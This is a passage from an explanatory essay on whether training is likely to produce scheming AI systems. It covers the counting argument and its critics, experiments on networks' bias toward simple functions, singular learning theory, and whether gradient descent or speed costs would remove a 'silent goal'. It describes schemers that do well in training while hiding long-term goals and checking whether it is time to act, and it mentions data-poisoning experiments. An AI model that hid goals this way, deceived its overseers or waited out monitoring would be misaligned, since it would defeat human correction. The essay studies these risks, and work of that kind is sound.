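Christiano's extra bits are a way of counting models. Much of the worry about scheming rests on a simpler count, which Carlsmith calls the counting argument. Many different long-term goals would give a system a reason to do well in training, while a system that does well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the systems that do well, so training will probably produce one.

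Carlsmith doesn't accept this version because it assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the individual systems. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which he calls hazy. There seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves serious attention. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human system that has goals, understands its situation and, unlike a plain predictor, has learned from human feedback on long real-world tasks.

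Belrose and Pope reject both versions. They reply mainly with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. Suppose a network is trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and an astronomical number of functions fit all 992 examples but get most of the other problems wrong. The share of functions that get more than half of the others right is too small for standard software to compute. By the logic of the counting argument, training should produce a network that has memorised the examples and can't add, but real networks do learn to add. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives anything a 50% chance. They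 put the probability that future systems will scheme spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger replied that the parallel argument should count programs instead of functions. In one commenter's example, a network can store a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A table of memorised answers fills half of that and leaves 4 million bits that could be anything, so 2^(4 million) programs memorise. A program that adds might take 8,000 bits, which leaves 7,992,000 bits free. Programs that add outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of 2^(3,992,000), so if we count programs, we should expect networks to generalise.

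Counting this way is the same as giving each program a probability of 2^(−length). A silent goal with 300 bits of overhead leaves 300 fewer bits free, so 2³⁰⁰ times as many programs implement the plain predictor as implement the predictor with any one such goal. The number of possible goals can make up for the length of the pointer, as the Kraft inequality shows, but not for the overhead. The counting argument is therefore weak for add-ons. It is stronger for replacements, where many goals are alternatives to a single pointer to the data. Hubinger thinks deceptive alignment is unlikely in systems trained only to predict, and worries more about the effects of later training.

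Belrose saw no reason to expect that arguments about programs carry over to neural networks. Whether they do is partly an empirical question.

### Do networks favour short descriptions?

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on functions small enough to study completely. Each function takes seven binary inputs and returns 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, so we can write a function as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights of a ten-layer network and recorded which function each setting computed. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method could shorten its string.

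The probability that a random network computed a particular function fell exponentially as the function's complexity rose. The number of functions rises exponentially with complexity, which nearly cancelled this effect, so random networks were about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one. If every function had been equally likely, almost all of the networks would have computed complicated ones. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), describes the cancellation as exact.

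Carlsmith had worried that results of this kind might be as circular as the frequency formula for names, but he found experiments like this one more interesting because their measure of complexity doesn't depend on the network.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and looked at what they did on the rest. For any such training set, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the data equally well, so a Bayesian learner's preference among them comes entirely from the prior. The same is true of a silent goal, which differs from the plain predictor only on inputs outside the training data. The trained networks roughly followed the Bayesian prediction. In a thousand runs from different starting points, they found many different functions. For the ordinary networks, the most common function was typically simpler than the target. This looks more like drawing from a distribution than picking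 the shortest description every time.

The effect of overhead depends heavily on the strength of the bias. Mingard and colleagues weakened networks' preference for simple functions by starting from larger random weights. These networks still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but they learned more complicated functions and made more mistakes on simple targets. If a network's preference were half as strong as the ideal, with probabilities of 2^(−length/2), then 100 bits of overhead would lower the odds of any one goal by a factor of 2⁵⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The Kraft inequality would also no longer limit the sum over all goals, because it only covers the full-strength version.

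These experiments can't show how a difference of a few bits affects training. Complexity sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, so some simple functions may be much rarer than the limit allows, and the compression measure is too crude to distinguish descriptions that differ by five bits. The functions in the study are also so small that a goal with 300 bits of overhead would be longer than any of them.

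Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, applies to networks of any size. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' measure of simplicity comes from this theory. Its free-energy formula estimates how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to a region of weights around a solution. In bits, and leaving out terms that don't grow with the data as fast, it is

−log₂(probability of the region) ≈ total log loss + λ log₂ n + a term shared by all regions,

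where n is the number of training examples. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as we allow less and less extra loss. A weight that the data pin down in the ordinary way adds one half to λ. With 10 trillion examples, log₂ n is about 43, so each such weight takes about 22 bits.

Suppose a silent goal's recogniser depends on ten weights, and a small change to any of them would make it misfire during training. The data then constrain all ten, which lowers the odds of the goal by about 216 bits. But if the recogniser has a wide margin for error, its weights can vary without causing a misfire. The goal then doesn't raise the learning coefficient, so this part of the formula gives the plain predictor no advantage. The remaining difference is a constant that depends on how many settings of the free weights happen to contain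 a goal. So under this formula, as under the two-part code, data can't count against a goal that never comes close to acting. The formula also doesn't give the number of bits that we would need to know.

### What gradient descent can detect

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch, without comparing the lengths of finished systems. Carlsmith uses this to argue that even very lopsided counts may not matter. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ goals that lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't. If each step can cut the remaining possibilities in half, 100 steps are enough to overcome the difference, and he guesses that training a very large model could take more than a million steps.

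A training step can favor one goal over another only if the goals differ in their effect on the loss. A silent goal has no effect on the loss, so even a million steps may not remove any of it unless something else counts against it. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. This would gradually remove machinery that serves only a silent goal, but it would leave machinery that the system also uses for prediction.

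Misfires affect the loss, but often by very little. If a forecaster has 30,000 bits of extra loss over 10 trillion predictions, that is three billionths of a bit per prediction. If the loss on individual predictions has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average over a batch of a million predictions varies by about 0.002 bits from one batch to the next. That variation is more than 600,000 times the extra loss per prediction, so the extra loss is too small to detect from the forecaster's average loss.

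But misfires aren't spread evenly over the predictions. If the 30,000 bits come from 10,000 misfires, each misfire produces a gradient that acts on the part of the network responsible. In the poisoning experiments, training picked up a consistent pattern from 250 documents among a vast amount of ordinary text, so 10,000 misfires with a common cause are probably enough for training to weaken that cause, though ten may not be.

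### The cost of extra reasoning

A silent goal can also raise the loss by using up computation that would otherwise improve the predictions. This is the speed argument against schemers, which have to keep checking whether it is time to act. People who worry most about scheming tend to think that such reasoning is easy for a capable system. Carlsmith finds that less plausible for systems only somewhat better than humans.

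His rough estimate was that ten steps of such reasoning would take up about 0.1% of a network's sequential steps. Suppose losing 0.1% of them raises the loss by a millionth of a bit per prediction. Over 10 trillion predictions, that adds 10 million bits, far more than any estimate of the goal's length. A goal that used 300 of a network's trillion parameters would take up less than a billionth of them. If losing parameters hurts predictions at the same rate as losing steps, those 300 parameters add only 3 bits of loss. For a network that needs all its capacity, running a goal could therefore add much more loss than storing it.

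The figure of a millionth of a bit is an assumption, and a network may have capacity to spare, since many predictions are easy and need little of its computation. A forecaster may also do most of the planning anyway to predict traders and union leaders, in which case the goal adds only the last few steps. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that speed matters less as networks get larger, because more of the slow but short algorithms fit inside them.

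Carlsmith thinks developers could make the extra reasoning take up a larger share of a system's resources. They could give the system less time, so that it has to do more of its reasoning in text that people can read. They could also make real opportunities harder to tell from traps, so that each check takes more work.
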